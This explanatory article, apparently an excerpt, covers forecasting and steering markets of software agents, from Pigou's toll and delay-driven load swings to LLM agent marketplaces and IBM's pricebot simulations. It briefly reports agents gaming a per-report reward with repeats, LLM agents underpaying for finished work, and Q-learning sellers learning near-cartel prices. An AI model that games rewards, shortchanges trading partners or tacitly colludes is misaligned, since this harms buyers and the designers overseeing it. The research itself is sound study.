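# Forecasting and steering the overall outcomes of large economies of computer agents

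## What it means to forecast and steer an economy of programs

An economy of programs is a market, or a group of linked markets, in which software makes many of the choices that people used to make, such as what to buy, how much to bid and what price to ask. Programs have set petrol prices, bid for advertising space and traded shares for years, and AI systems now also haggle over second-hand goods for their owners. Forecasting such an economy means predicting the combined result of these choices. Steering it means changing the rules, the prices, the information or the programs themselves to move that result towards a stated aim, such as lower prices or a smaller risk of a crash.

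A computational agent is a program that makes economic choices on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. For example, if a woman who sells phone cases online has a program adjust her price every few minutes, the program is the agent and she is the principal. In *Diagon*, a test market for AI agents, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) describe the principal as whoever owns the budget and the objectives. If thousands of sellers run such programs, the average price of a phone case across the marketplace is an aggregate outcome, meaning a result of the economy as a whole rather than of any one seller. The company that makes the pricing software has a short-term product goal, which is a result that it can measure and that brings it rewards within weeks or months. That goal might be to gain new subscriptions by the end of the quarter, regardless of the average price of phone cases.

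### Pigou's two roads

The overall outcome can be bad even if nobody behaves badly. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) names the economist Arthur Pigou, writing in 1920, as probably the first to notice this in traffic, and his example is still the shortest illustration.

Suppose everyone in a town drives to work at the same hour and can take either a highway or a shortcut. The highway always takes one hour. The shortcut takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes fifteen minutes if a quarter of the town uses it and an hour if everyone does. *Resource Augmentation* (Roughgarden, 2020) shows that drivers keep switching to the shortcut until everyone is on it and the trip takes an hour, because the shortcut is faster as long as anyone is left on the highway. This outcome is an equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour.

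A planner could do better by splitting drivers evenly between the two roads. The average travel time, $x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1$, is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it is 3/4 of an hour. Compared with the equilibrium, half the drivers save thirty minutes and the other half lose nothing. But the even split isn't stable, because each driver on the highway could save half an hour by switching to the shortcut. The price of anarchy is the ratio between the equilibrium outcome and the best achievable one, measured here by average travel time, so it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

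The cause is an externality, an effect, good or bad, that one agent's action has on others and that its own reward leaves out. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) uses congestion as its example. A driver who takes the freeway to save a minute or two delays every other driver by a few seconds, and those delays add up to more than the time saved. On the shortcut, an extra driver is delayed by $x$ and delays the other drivers by a combined $x$, so the total delay is $2x$ and the driver experiences half of it.

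When travel times rise linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any network. It can be higher when they rise more steeply. If the shortcut in the same town takes $x^{10}$ hours, it stays almost as fast as an empty road until nearly everyone is on it, and the price of anarchy is about 3.5. Roughgarden shows that this ratio grows without limit as the exponent rises. Real networks seem to have a lower price of anarchy than such examples. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate for Singapore in which an upper bound on the ratio was between 1.11 and 1.22.

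The arithmetic is the same if navigation programs choose the routes, but a single firm may run a great many of those programs. Wang and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games*, study competing navigation platforms that each minimise the travel time of only their own users. Under their set-up, one platform guiding every driver in Pigou's town would choose the even split. Two platforms with half the town each would together send two thirds of the drivers down the shortcut, for an average of 7/9 of an hour, and the average would rise back towards a full hour as the number of platforms grew. These results assume that users obey, but with two platforms, a driver sent to the highway could save twenty minutes by ignoring the advice. Wang and Anastasopoulos therefore give users a tolerance, so that they follow the advice unless ignoring it would save more than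 a set amount. In their numerical example, on a slightly larger network, raising the tolerance could lower travel times, though a gap to the best outcome could remain.

### A toll, and who gains from it

The standard remedy, also named after Pigou, is to charge agents for the externality. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) sets the toll on each road to the traffic at the optimum multiplied by the rate at which extra traffic slows the road. For the shortcut, that toll is worth half an hour. Drivers now compare $x + 1/2$ with 1, so they stop switching when traffic is evenly split.

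Under the toll, half the town spends an hour on the highway, and the other half drives for thirty minutes and pays the equivalent of thirty more. Each driver still bears a total of one hour. The whole gain, a quarter of an hour per head, goes to whoever collects the toll, and drivers benefit only if the collector hands it back. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) notes that whenever travel time is a straight-line function of traffic, such pricing does not reduce what drivers bear once tolls count as a cost.

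The toll works well when there are so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects traffic. With a finite number of agents, according to *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019), the best outcome is still an equilibrium under the toll, but there can be others, and the worst-case price of anarchy is higher than with no toll. The evidence from real road pricing also only partly supports the theory. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) note in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* that reviews find benefits greater than costs, but that these benefits come mainly from people making fewer car trips, and much less clearly from drivers spreading out over better routes.

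### The designer's problem

A toll is one part of a mechanism, the set of rules that turns agents' actions into allocations and payments. An auction format is another example. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, write the problem of choosing a mechanism for learning agents as

$$\max_{\theta} \; J(\theta, \pi^*(\theta)).$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) stands for the rules, $J$ for the aggregate outcome that the designer wants to raise, and $\pi^*(\theta)$ for how the agents end up behaving under those rules. Chen and colleagues add the constraint that no person may fall below some reference level, such as what they get in the existing market. Simulated economies for testing policy use the same two-level form.

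In Pigou's town, $\theta$ is the toll $t$, measured in hours. In response, a share $1 - t$ of drivers takes the shortcut. Average travel time is therefore $(1-t)^2 + t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/2$. The toll an operator chooses depends on its objective $J$. An operator paid a bonus for usage would set the toll at zero, which gives the longest average travel time. An operator paid on toll revenue would maximise $t(1-t)$ and choose $1/2$, which matches the socially best toll only by a coincidence of this example.

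Forecasting is hard because $\theta$ appears twice. A new rule has a direct effect, which is usually simple, but it also changes what the agents do, and they then respond to the changes in each other's behavior. A designer who pays for one thing may get something similar instead. When Chen and colleagues paid a simulated monitor for each report, they received a flood of repeats. In the two-road town, one line of algebra gives the agents' response, but in most economies nobody has a formula for it.

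Sometimes the agents never settle down at all. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, analysed two roads on which travel time is proportional to traffic, a case so benign that the price of anarchy is exactly 1. Their drivers learn with a common algorithm: after each round, every driver shifts some probability away from the road that was slower. If $x_n$ is the share on one road in round $n$ and the two roads are identical, then

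$$x_{n+1} = \frac{x_n}{x_n + (1-x_n)\,e^{a(x_n - 1/2)}},$$

where $a$ grows with total traffic and with the speed of learning. Start with 60 percent of drivers on one road. At $a = 4$ the split is almost even after a single round. At $a = 20$ the share goes from 60 percent to 17, then to 99, then to below 1, and from there nearly the whole town swings back and forth together. Each driver is correcting a real mistake, and they all correct it at once. As traffic grows, average travel time approaches twice the optimum. Between roads that are not identical, the swings can become chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. The average share on each road over time still equals the equilibrium share, so a monthly traffic count would show nothing wrong.

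### The Lucas critique

Past data, the obvious alternative if algebra fails, can mislead forecasters when someone is about to change the rules. The economist Robert Lucas explained why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Relations in past data reflect how people behaved under the old rules. New rules give people reasons to behave differently, so the old relations may fail.

Lucas's best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, the Phillips curve, which the large forecasting models of the time treated as something a government could exploit for good. In Lucas's model, a seller who sees the price of their own product rise can't tell whether demand for it has grown or whether all prices are going up, so they raise output a little. Output then follows

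$$\text{output} = \text{trend} + c \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation}).$$

While average inflation stays constant, the data show a stable link between inflation and output. If a government tries to use this link by permanently raising inflation, expected inflation rises too, and the gap between actual and expected inflation returns to zero. The model fitted past data well but was wrong about the effect of this policy.

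The errors can be large. Lucas compared two investment tax credits of equal size, one that comes often but never lasts and one that arrives unexpectedly and stays. With his figures, the first has about seven times the effect of the second, because firms that expect a credit to end soon buy their machines now, while firms that think it permanent have no reason to hurry. Lucas also argued against forgetting the long run and aiming for good results "in the next few quarters" in the hope that behaviour shifts slowly. He called that hope "both false and misleading", since some shifts are immediate and the slow ones still belong in the calculation. He advised policymakers to announce rules openly and keep to them, because outsiders can predict people's responses only when they and the people affected understand the policy in the same way.

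Pigou's town is a small example of the problem. Years of records without a toll would show every driver taking the shortcut every morning. Someone who extrapolated from those records would wrongly conclude that a toll would raise money without changing anyone's route.

The Lucas critique applies to programs that learn, and probably takes effect faster than it does with people. A program with fixed code carries on as before until its principal notices and replaces it, so the critique does not apply to it at first. Programs also add a difficulty that Lucas did not have to consider, because a company can swap the model inside millions of agents overnight while every market rule stays the same. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that findings about one generation of AI agents may not hold for the next, and that even slight differences in behaviour can grow large in equilibrium.

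### Ways to forecast and things to change

Mathematical analysis is one of four main ways to forecast an aggregate outcome. As in Pigou's example, it gives exact answers and shows why they hold, but it needs assumptions about behaviour. Chotibut and colleagues show how much the answers can depend on assuming that agents reach equilibrium. A second way is to forecast from past data, which works well as long as the rules and the agents stay the same.

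In a simulation, researchers can test changes that no real city would permit. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) fed the recommendations of four real navigation services into models of three cities and varied the share of drivers who followed them. The advice substantially changed road use, and it cut carbon dioxide emissions when traffic was light. But the results of a simulation are only as reliable as its simulated agents. *General Social Agents* (2025) suggests in a footnote that AI agents standing in for people are less exposed to the Lucas critique, if at all, because they are flexible. That is plausible for agents that can read a new rule and react to it, but they may not react as people would, so the paper first tests its agents against human data from related settings.

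A live experiment avoids this doubt by observing real agents and users. Chen and colleagues cite one in which agents traded books for 201 people. But a trial with a few hundred participants can miss effects that appear only when everyone uses an agent.

An economy of programs can be steered by changing its rules, its prices, the information available to agents, or the agents themselves. Tolls are the standard example of steering by price. *Diagon* illustrates how unreliable intuition is about the other three. In it, Liu and colleagues simulated a market in which 25 agents, built on five different large language models (AI models trained on text), hired one another to do office and programming tasks.

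- They changed a rule, so that the market replaced its poorest agents six times as fast. Harsher competition lowered both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth.
- They changed the information, and told each agent which model family it was dealing with. Trade between families fell sharply, with no gain in quality or wealth to show for it.
- They changed the agents, by instructing them to be honest or collaborative. This did not consistently reduce the underpayment for finished work that troubled the market.

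Information can also help. Carissimo and colleagues simulated drivers that learn by trial and error on a congested network, and a recommender that chose which signals they saw while learning. The recommender led the drivers to the best overall outcome without tolls or orders, even when there were many drivers. But it had to predict how each driver would react, which is a demanding requirement. It also needed drivers who were open to influence, because in theory a perfectly rational driver in such a network ignores the advice.

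Four questions apply to any economy of this kind, from the competing programs of the 1980s to the AI agent markets of 2026. What happened in aggregate? Who forecast it, how, and how accurately? What did people do to steer it, and did that work? Which short-term product or profit goals conflicted with those efforts?

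## Programs competing for computing resources

In the 1980s, offices and laboratories linked their computers into networks, so that a program started on one machine could run part of its work on another. Each program chose a machine using its latest report of which ones were busy, and nobody scheduled the whole network. Bernardo Huberman, a researcher at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), described these networks in a magazine article, *The Ecology of Computation*, as open systems in which programs make local decisions with imperfect and sometimes outdated information. He and his PARC colleague Tad Hogg modelled such a network as an economy in their chapter of a 1988 book, also called *The Ecology of Computation*. The model's main forecast was that the load could swing endlessly between machines, even though every program chose the one that looked better.

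### A model with old and noisy information

Huberman and Hogg restated the model in a chapter of *1992 Lectures in Complex Systems*, edited by Nadel and Stein (1993). Many programs choose between two resources, which could be two machines or two databases. If $f$ is the share of programs on resource 1, then

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \alpha(\rho - f).$$

Here $\alpha$ (alpha) is the rate at which each program reconsiders its choice. At $\alpha = 2$ per second, each program reconsiders twice a second on average, at random times independent of the others. The probability that a program picks resource 1 when it reconsiders is $\rho$ (rho). If 40 percent of programs are on resource 1 but 60 percent of those reconsidering would pick it, the share on resource 1, $f$, rises until the two percentages match.

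The value of $\rho$ depends on the payoffs $G_1$ and $G_2$, which measure something like speed or accuracy and change with crowding. Programs estimate each payoff with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$ (sigma), which gives

$$\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{G_1 - G_2}{2\sigma}\right)\right].$$

The error function, erf, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the programs split evenly when payoffs are equal, and nearly all of them choose the better resource when the payoff gap is much larger than $\sigma$. Programs choosing at time $t$ use the payoffs from time $t - \tau$, where $\tau$ (tau) is the delay.

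In Huberman and Hogg's running example, the payoffs of two resources are $G_1 = 4 + 7f - 5.333f^2$ and $G_2 = 4 + 3f$, where $f$ is the share of programs using resource 1. The payoff of resource 1 rises at first as more programs join, because they can share partial results, and then falls as the resource fills up. The average payoff is highest, at 6.25, when three quarters of the programs use resource 1. With noise of $\sigma = 1/4$ and no delay, the share settles at about 70 percent, and the average payoff is only 0.3 percent below its maximum.

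### When delay makes the load swing

Delay has a much larger effect. While resource 1 is filling up, old reports still show it as free, so programs keep arriving after they should have stopped. Once the reports show that it is crowded, programs start leaving and continue to leave for too long.

To find how much delay the system can bear, suppose that near the steady state each extra percentage point on resource 1 lowers $\rho$ by $k$ points. Let $u$ be the distance of $f$ from its steady value. For small $u$, the model becomes

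$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\alpha\,u(t) - \alpha k\,u(t-\tau).$$

A deviation that grows or shrinks as $e^{\lambda t}$ must satisfy

$$\lambda + \alpha + \alpha k e^{-\lambda\tau} = 0.$$

The system is stable if every solution $\lambda$ has a negative real part. At the border of stability there is a swing that neither grows nor dies, so $\lambda = i\omega$, where $\omega$ is the swing's frequency. Separating the real and imaginary parts gives $\cos\omega\tau = -1/k$ and $\omega = \alpha\sqrt{k^2-1}$. The steady state therefore loses stability once

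$$\alpha\tau > \frac{\arccos(-1/k)}{\sqrt{k^2-1}}.$$

For $k = 2$ the limit is about 1.21. If programs reconsider once a second on average, reports more than 1.21 seconds old cause swings, and at the limit each swing lasts three times the delay. If $k$ is below 1, no frequency meets the condition, and the system stays stable however old the reports are. In the running example $k$ is about 3.41, so the limit is only 0.57.

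The formula implies that developers would push the network towards instability if they competed to offer programs that judge loads more precisely and switch sooner, although each improvement looks good when they test one program alone. Smaller errors make $\rho$ respond more sharply to payoffs, which raises $k$, and faster switching raises $\alpha$.

As the delay grows further, the swings in the running example change from regular to chaotic, and the network spends little time near its best split. The rise and fall of $G_1$ helps explain the irregularity. In a cruder version of the model, where all programs reconsider at once every $\tau$ units of time, the share on resource 1 goes from 50 percent to 97 percent, then to below 0.1 percent, then back to 50 percent. A smooth rule with such a three-step cycle also has cycles of every other possible length, and paths that never repeat.

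In Chotibut and colleagues' routing model, drivers overshot because they all adjusted at once after each round. Huberman and Hogg's programs move at separate, random times, but because their information is out of date, they make the same mistake for as long as the delay lasts. Ethereum's fee rule also uses delayed feedback, adjusting the price of space on a blockchain based on how full the previous block was.

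### Rewarding diversity

In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman proposed a remedy that needs no central scheduler. They divided the programs into types that use information of different ages, and let the types that earned more grow at the expense of the rest. If $f_s$ is the share of programs of type $s$, and $\eta_s$ (eta) is the share of the total payoff that this type earns, then

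$$\frac{df_s}{dt} = \gamma(\eta_s - f_s),$$

where $\gamma$ (gamma) is the speed at which rewards change the population.

Older information can help when the load follows a repeating pattern. If the load repeats every 22 time units, a report exactly 22 units old accurately describes the present. In Huberman and Hogg's simulation, the basic delay was 10 units, and the types of agent added between 0 and 40 to it. The types that added about 12, 26 and 34 grew most, because their total delays of 22, 36 and 44 matched the main rhythms of the system. As these types spread, they weakened the swings in load that had favoured them. The chaos died away, and the load settled at exactly the level it would have reached with no delay. When Huberman and Hogg disturbed the system later in the run, it soon returned to that level.

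A mix of program types stabilises the load. Programs with reports of different ages react to different phases of a swing, so some move to a resource while others leave it. With a narrower range of delays, the simulated system kept oscillating. Rewards proportional to the square of the payoff calmed the system faster, but when Huberman and Hogg gave all the rewards to roughly the top tenth of performers, it never settled. A few programs can benefit from predicting a swing, but if most of them act on the same prediction, they change the swing and the prediction fails. Proposals to have financial agents use more varied trading rules apply the same idea.

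The equations above describe an infinitely large population, so they leave out a weakness in the remedy. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, simulated 5,000 agents and found long calm periods broken by sudden bursts of instability. Once the load is steady, old and new reports show the same load, so every type of agent earns the same and rewards no longer keep the mix of types from changing. The mix drifts at random until it no longer stabilises the system. A burst follows, the types again earn different amounts, and the rewards restore a stabilising mix. In a simpler simulation with 2,000 agents and three delays, faster switching between types made the bursts shorter but more frequent.

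Huberman and Hogg named other limits in their chapter for Nadel and Stein. They had studied only diversity in delays, and only rewards that reflect performance at the time they are given. A chance fluctuation could also wipe out the types of program that keep the system stable, so the system needs many programs of each type or a steady supply of new ones. A fixed mix of types would be enough in an unchanging network, but not in one where machines crash and new tasks arrive.

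Other researchers tried to reduce the same swings without a diverse population. *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments* (Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues, 2004) extended the model to many resources and stabilised it by smoothing the response over time, or by having agents that share a resource use the average of its payoffs. *Efficiency through disinformation* considers clients that choose between two servers using delayed reports of waiting times. The servers can give false reports or turn clients away, which damps the swings but adds random fluctuations and makes the system slower to adapt when conditions change.

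### A real market for idle machines

Hogg and Huberman had left open how programs would receive their rewards. A market rewards programs with money, so those that choose well earn more and can outbid the others. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built such a market, *Spawn*, for the idle time of office workstations. Each task received a budget based on its priority and bid in auctions for slices of processor time.

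When Spawn ran four tasks on a network of nine machines, prices fluctuated but stayed roughly in equilibrium, and the price ratio between the two types of machine closely matched the ratio of their speeds. When a short, high-priority task arrived, it drove up the price, briefly took over much of the network and finished. The overall outcome was orderly, as economic theory would predict. But Huberman and Hogg conceded that a central scheduler could have run such a small network adequately, so Spawn was a weak test of what happens at scale. They also expected problems from more sophisticated programs that anticipate future loads to get more resources for themselves.

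The machines' owners were the more immediate obstacle. They feared that a visiting program might crash a workstation or use more of it than they had agreed to. Owners who did little heavy computing gained nothing by joining, since they had no use for the currency their machines earned. Huberman and Hogg concluded that such a market would need real money and therefore much better security.

### Designing each agent's reward

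David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, of the NASA Ames Research Center, started instead with a desired total, $G$, and looked for rewards that would lead self-interested learning agents to raise it. Their paper *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* describes the traditional solution, which is to give every agent $G$ itself as its reward. All agents then have the same aim, but in a large system one agent's effect on $G$ is obscured by the effects of all the others, so the agent can hardly learn from its reward.

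Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, use a difference reward instead:

$$D = G(\text{with the agent}) - G(\text{without the agent}).$$

The "wonderful life utility", $D$, is named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. The agent's choice has no effect on the second term, so any change in its behaviour that raises $D$ raises $G$ by the same amount. The subtraction also removes most of the other agents' influence, which gives the agent a clearer signal about its own.

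Suppose ten programs have one job each. A job takes $x$ minutes on a shared machine that $x$ programs are using. Each program also has its own machine, on which the job always takes ten minutes. If every program minimises its own time, nine or ten use the shared machine, for a total of 91 or 100 minutes. The best arrangement puts five on the shared machine, for a total of $5 \times 5 + 5 \times 10 = 75$ minutes.

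Now let $G$ be minus the total time, and reward each program with $D$. The $x$-th program to join the shared machine adds $x^2 - (x-1)^2 = 2x - 1$ minutes to the total: $x$ minutes for itself and one for each of the others. The fifth program would add 9 minutes by joining and 10 by staying on its own machine, so it joins. A sixth would add 11 by joining, so it stays on its own machine. The difference reward is in effect Pigou's toll, but it is built into the program's objective rather than charged in money.

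Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on economist W. Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem, in which people enjoy a bar only when it is not too crowded. In their version, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights every week. A night with $x$ visitors adds $x e^{-x/6}$ to the total, an amount that is highest with six visitors. The agents learned by trial and error from one of three rewards. A typical run had the following results after 2,000 weeks.

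| Reward to each agent | How agents spread over the week | Average total reward per week |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share of the night's reward | Evenly, about 24 a night | 3.25 |
| The total, $G$ | In between | 6.01 |
| The difference reward, $D$ | Six on each of six nights, 132 on the other | 13.05 |

Agents rewarded with $G$ reached the best outcome, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as agents rewarded with $D$.

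The winning arrangement comes close to the best possible total reward, but it leaves 132 agents on one severely overcrowded night so that the other 36 can have a good one. If each night's reward were shared equally among the agents attending, those 132 would get less than if everyone had spread out evenly. They stay because their reward is $D$, and one more visitor would slightly spoil a good night. If the agents worked for 168 different people, 132 of those people would have a reason to reprogram theirs.

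To use a difference reward, a designer must control what the agents learn from. A firm that owns all its routers has this control, and Wolpert and colleagues report that routers using the method carried significantly more traffic than routers using the conventional shortest-path rule. In a marketplace where agents serve rival principals, the designer lacks this control unless someone pays or charges the difference in real money. The designer must also be able to state $G$ and calculate what it would have been without a given agent. In the bar example, this requires only the attendance on the night the agent chose. It is harder when one agent's action sets off a chain of others, because the designer must then estimate everything the agent affected, though not how the whole system works. Even when these conditions are met, the theory guarantees only an outcome that no single agent could improve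 by itself, and reaching a better one may require several agents to change together.

### Tests with learning agents and language models

Recent experiments study these problems with agents that learn or that run on language models. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) derives a similar delay limit for a regulator that punishes agents based on outdated statistics, then simulates 240 agents. Agents that reacted at once to the latest signal were perfectly stable without delay, but with a delay of eight steps or more, 96 percent of their runs broke into large swings. Agents with a fixed policy never showed these swings. Agents that learned from accumulated punishments partly resisted the effects of delay, but only about 42 percent of their runs were stable even without it. In this model, as in Huberman and Hogg's, the danger comes from reacting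 quickly to old information.

Language models add a reason for agents to move together even when their information is current, because many of them may run on the same model. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied this in the minority game, a relative of the bar problem in which agents choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. In their analysis, agents on a weaker model lean towards one side with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, and agents on a stronger model choose the opposite side with probability $q$. The stronger agents win until their share of the population reaches

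$$s^* = \frac{2\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon + 2q - 1}.$$

Past that point, their own side is the crowded one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$, they reach that point when they make up a quarter of the population.

Chong and colleagues then ran a pilot with eleven agents, some on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small and noisy advantage over the Flash-Lite agents, two or three had none, and six did worse. This is a case of monoculture, the dependence of many agents on the same model, data or rule, so that their errors coincide. The researchers tried to reduce it by giving each agent a private random number, a simple form of Huberman and Hogg's diversity. This did not restore the advantage, and few choices in the logs followed the number. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that designers can't rely on a line in a prompt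 to create diversity.

Groups of language models also misjudge capacity, sometimes overloading a resource and sometimes leaving part of it unused. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), twenty agents that could talk to each other formed social groups, and attendance hovered slightly above the bar's limit. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that overloads were more frequent with larger models, though Chong and colleagues note that prompts and other settings also varied with model size. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents leave new capacity idle.

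Diversity among agents may help only when the resource they compete for is relatively plentiful. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents, built on small and old language models, compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. When it could serve more than about half of them, a mix of models combined with learning brought overloads close to zero. When it could serve fewer, the same combination produced more overloads than a group of identical agents making independent random choices. The identical agents had an advantage, because Johnson set the odds of their choices to match the capacity, which the other agents did not know. Still, a designer who knows the capacity and can set those odds has a simple way to reduce overloads when the resource is scarce, without diverse models or learning.

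## Price-setting programs, from IBM's simulations to petrol stations

Programs that compete for machines mostly take prices as given, but programs in online shops can set them. IBM's Information Economies project tried to forecast what would happen once most sellers used such programs. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000) reviewed the project's results in *Dynamic pricing by software agents* and expected billions of software agents to be trading with people and one another within a decade.

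They reasoned that if most buyers used comparison sites, which they called shopbots, sellers would have to keep adjusting the prices of millions of goods. People could not keep up, so sellers would hand the job to programs, or "pricebots". Shopbots could already list about fifty offers for a book within twenty seconds. One bookseller, Books.com, already had a program that looked up a book's price at Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders and then set Books.com's price slightly below the lowest of the three.

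Sellers did adopt such programs. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing. It was harder to forecast the level of prices these programs would produce.

### Five sellers and three pricing rules

In IBM's main example, five sellers offer the same book. A quarter of buyers check the price of one seller, picked at random. Another quarter check two, and the remaining half compare all five. Buyers take the cheapest offer they have seen, provided it is below the most they are willing to pay, which varies evenly between 0 and 1 across buyers. The book costs nothing to produce. If a seller's offer is the best one seen by a share $s$ of buyers, its profit per buyer in the market is

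$$s \, p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is its price and $1-p$ is the share of those buyers who are willing to pay it. Profit is highest at $p = 0.5$. In a cartel, all five sellers would charge 0.5 and each would earn $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$.

Kephart and colleagues gave the sellers one of three rules.

- A game-theoretic seller draws its price at random from a range of prices. The odds are set so that no seller could gain by using different ones, assuming that nobody sees the others' prices first.
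- A myopic seller looks at its rivals' current prices and picks the price that pays most until somebody changes theirs. This is a myopic best response, because it assumes that the others will not react.
- A trial-and-error seller knows nothing about buyers or rivals. It keeps moving its price in one direction until its profit falls, and then turns around.

When all five sellers used the same rule, their average profit was 0.0129 with the game-theoretic rule, 0.0337 with the myopic rule and 0.0387 with trial and error. The trial-and-error sellers, which had the least information, came closest to the profit of a cartel.

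The game-theoretic sellers earn little because of the buyers' habits. When a seller draws 0.5, the top of the range, every other seller charges less. It sells only to its fifth of the buyers who check a single price, or 5 percent of the market, and earns $0.05 \times 0.25 = 0.0125$. In equilibrium, every price in the range must earn this same average profit.

### The price-war cycle

Myopic sellers never settle on a price. Suppose all five charge 0.5 and one of them cuts its price by a tiny amount. It now wins a fifth of the buyers who check one price, two fifths of those who check two, and everyone who compares all five:

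$$0.25 \times \tfrac{1}{5} + 0.25 \times \tfrac{2}{5} + 0.5 = 0.65.$$

Its profit jumps from 0.05 to about 0.16. The next seller to reprice undercuts it, and prices slide.

The slide stops when being the cheapest seller earns no more than being the dearest. The dearest seller can always charge 0.5 and earn 0.0125 from the 5 percent of buyers who look no further. Undercutting therefore stops paying at the price where

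$$0.65\,p(1-p) = 0.0125, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.0196.$$

The next seller to reprice jumps back to 0.5. The others then raise their prices too, each to slightly below the last, and prices start falling again. (Kephart and colleagues put the cheapest seller's share at 80 percent in their text, but their threshold of 0.0196 fits 65 percent.) Despite the endless price wars, the sellers spend enough of each cycle at high prices to earn about two thirds of a cartel's profit.

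Sellers that set prices by trial and error earn more, but only while no seller changes its pricing rule. The table gives one seller's average profit against four rivals that all use the same rule.

| Rule of the single seller | Against four game-theoretic sellers | Against four myopic sellers | Against four trial-and-error sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic | 0.0129 | 0.0119 | 0.0536 |
| Myopic | 0.0185 | 0.0337 | 0.0690 |
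| Trial and error | 0.0134 | 0.0136 | 0.0387 |

A myopic seller among four trial-and-error sellers earns 0.0690, because it can slightly undercut their high prices and take most of the market. The other four drop from 0.0387 to 0.0225. Kephart and colleagues concluded that each of them would then switch too, until all five were myopic and earned 0.0337 each. A seller that switched back alone would earn only 0.0136. The sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by switching but all earn less once everyone has switched, though much of their loss is a gain for buyers.

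The forecast depends on sellers being able to follow the myopic rule, which requires full knowledge of buyers' habits and rivals' prices. Kephart and colleagues thought real sellers would rarely know so much about buyers and might have to use something closer to trial and error.

### Sellers that look ahead

A myopic seller ignores the retaliation that its price cut will provoke. To add foresight, the IBM researchers used Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from experience what each action is worth, including its later consequences. The program keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, one for each price $a$ it could charge in each situation $s$, such as a given set of rival prices. After every period, it updates the entry it has just used:

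$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. The discount factor $\delta$ is the weight of next period's profit relative to today's, so a patient seller has a $\delta$ close to 1. Suppose the old estimate is 0.20, the profit is 0.10 and the best estimate for the new situation is 0.30. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the new estimate is $0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times (0.10 + 0.15) = 0.205$. The program mostly charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another as an experiment.

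Kephart and colleagues tested this in a market with two sellers. When both were myopic, each earned 0.0892. A Q-learner facing a myopic rival learned to undercut as usual until the price reached 0.196, and then to drop straight to 0.037. The rival's best reply was then to return to 0.5, so the pair skipped the least profitable part of the cycle. The Q-learner's profit rose to 0.1089 and its rival's to 0.1076.

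Two Q-learners did better still, earning 0.1254 and 0.1171. One of them learned to end each price war so early that prices never fell below 0.44. Together they made 97 percent of the most that two sellers could earn in this market, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Their learning never fully converged, and the researchers had no theory that guaranteed such a result.

### A race to reprice

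The IBM researchers also found that when all sellers were myopic, the one that changed its prices most often earned the most. They considered an arms race in repricing speed inevitable and estimated how it might affect comparison sites. If Amazon checked rivals' prices for a million titles every day, one competitor might do so every hour and another every ten minutes. If a dozen more booksellers joined in, a single comparison site could receive over a billion requests a day. The site would earn nothing from these requests, because the programs would neither buy books nor look at advertisements.

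This is an externality, and the proposed remedy, a charge per request, resembles Pigou's toll. Even a fraction of a cent would make sellers stop once another check was worth less than the charge. Sellers could also wait until a buyer asked before setting a price, but two sellers that both did this might query each other forever. Kephart and colleagues suggested a quick auction for each buyer instead, with the booksellers as bidders.

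Buyers' habits could cycle as well. In one simulation, buyers paid for price quotes, and each additional quote cost less than the last. The shares of buyers who checked one, two or three prices then kept rising and falling. So a forecast that assumes buyers' behaviour is fixed can be wrong even if it models the sellers correctly.

Later work supports the prediction that speed matters, but suggests that it can hurt buyers. Lee's review of the field, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), cites Brown and MacKay's finding that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology.

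### From high prices to collusion

Many economists use "collusion" only for a scheme in which sellers keep prices high because each expects the others to punish a price cut, so high prices alone do not prove it. Collusion is tacit when sellers do this without any agreement.

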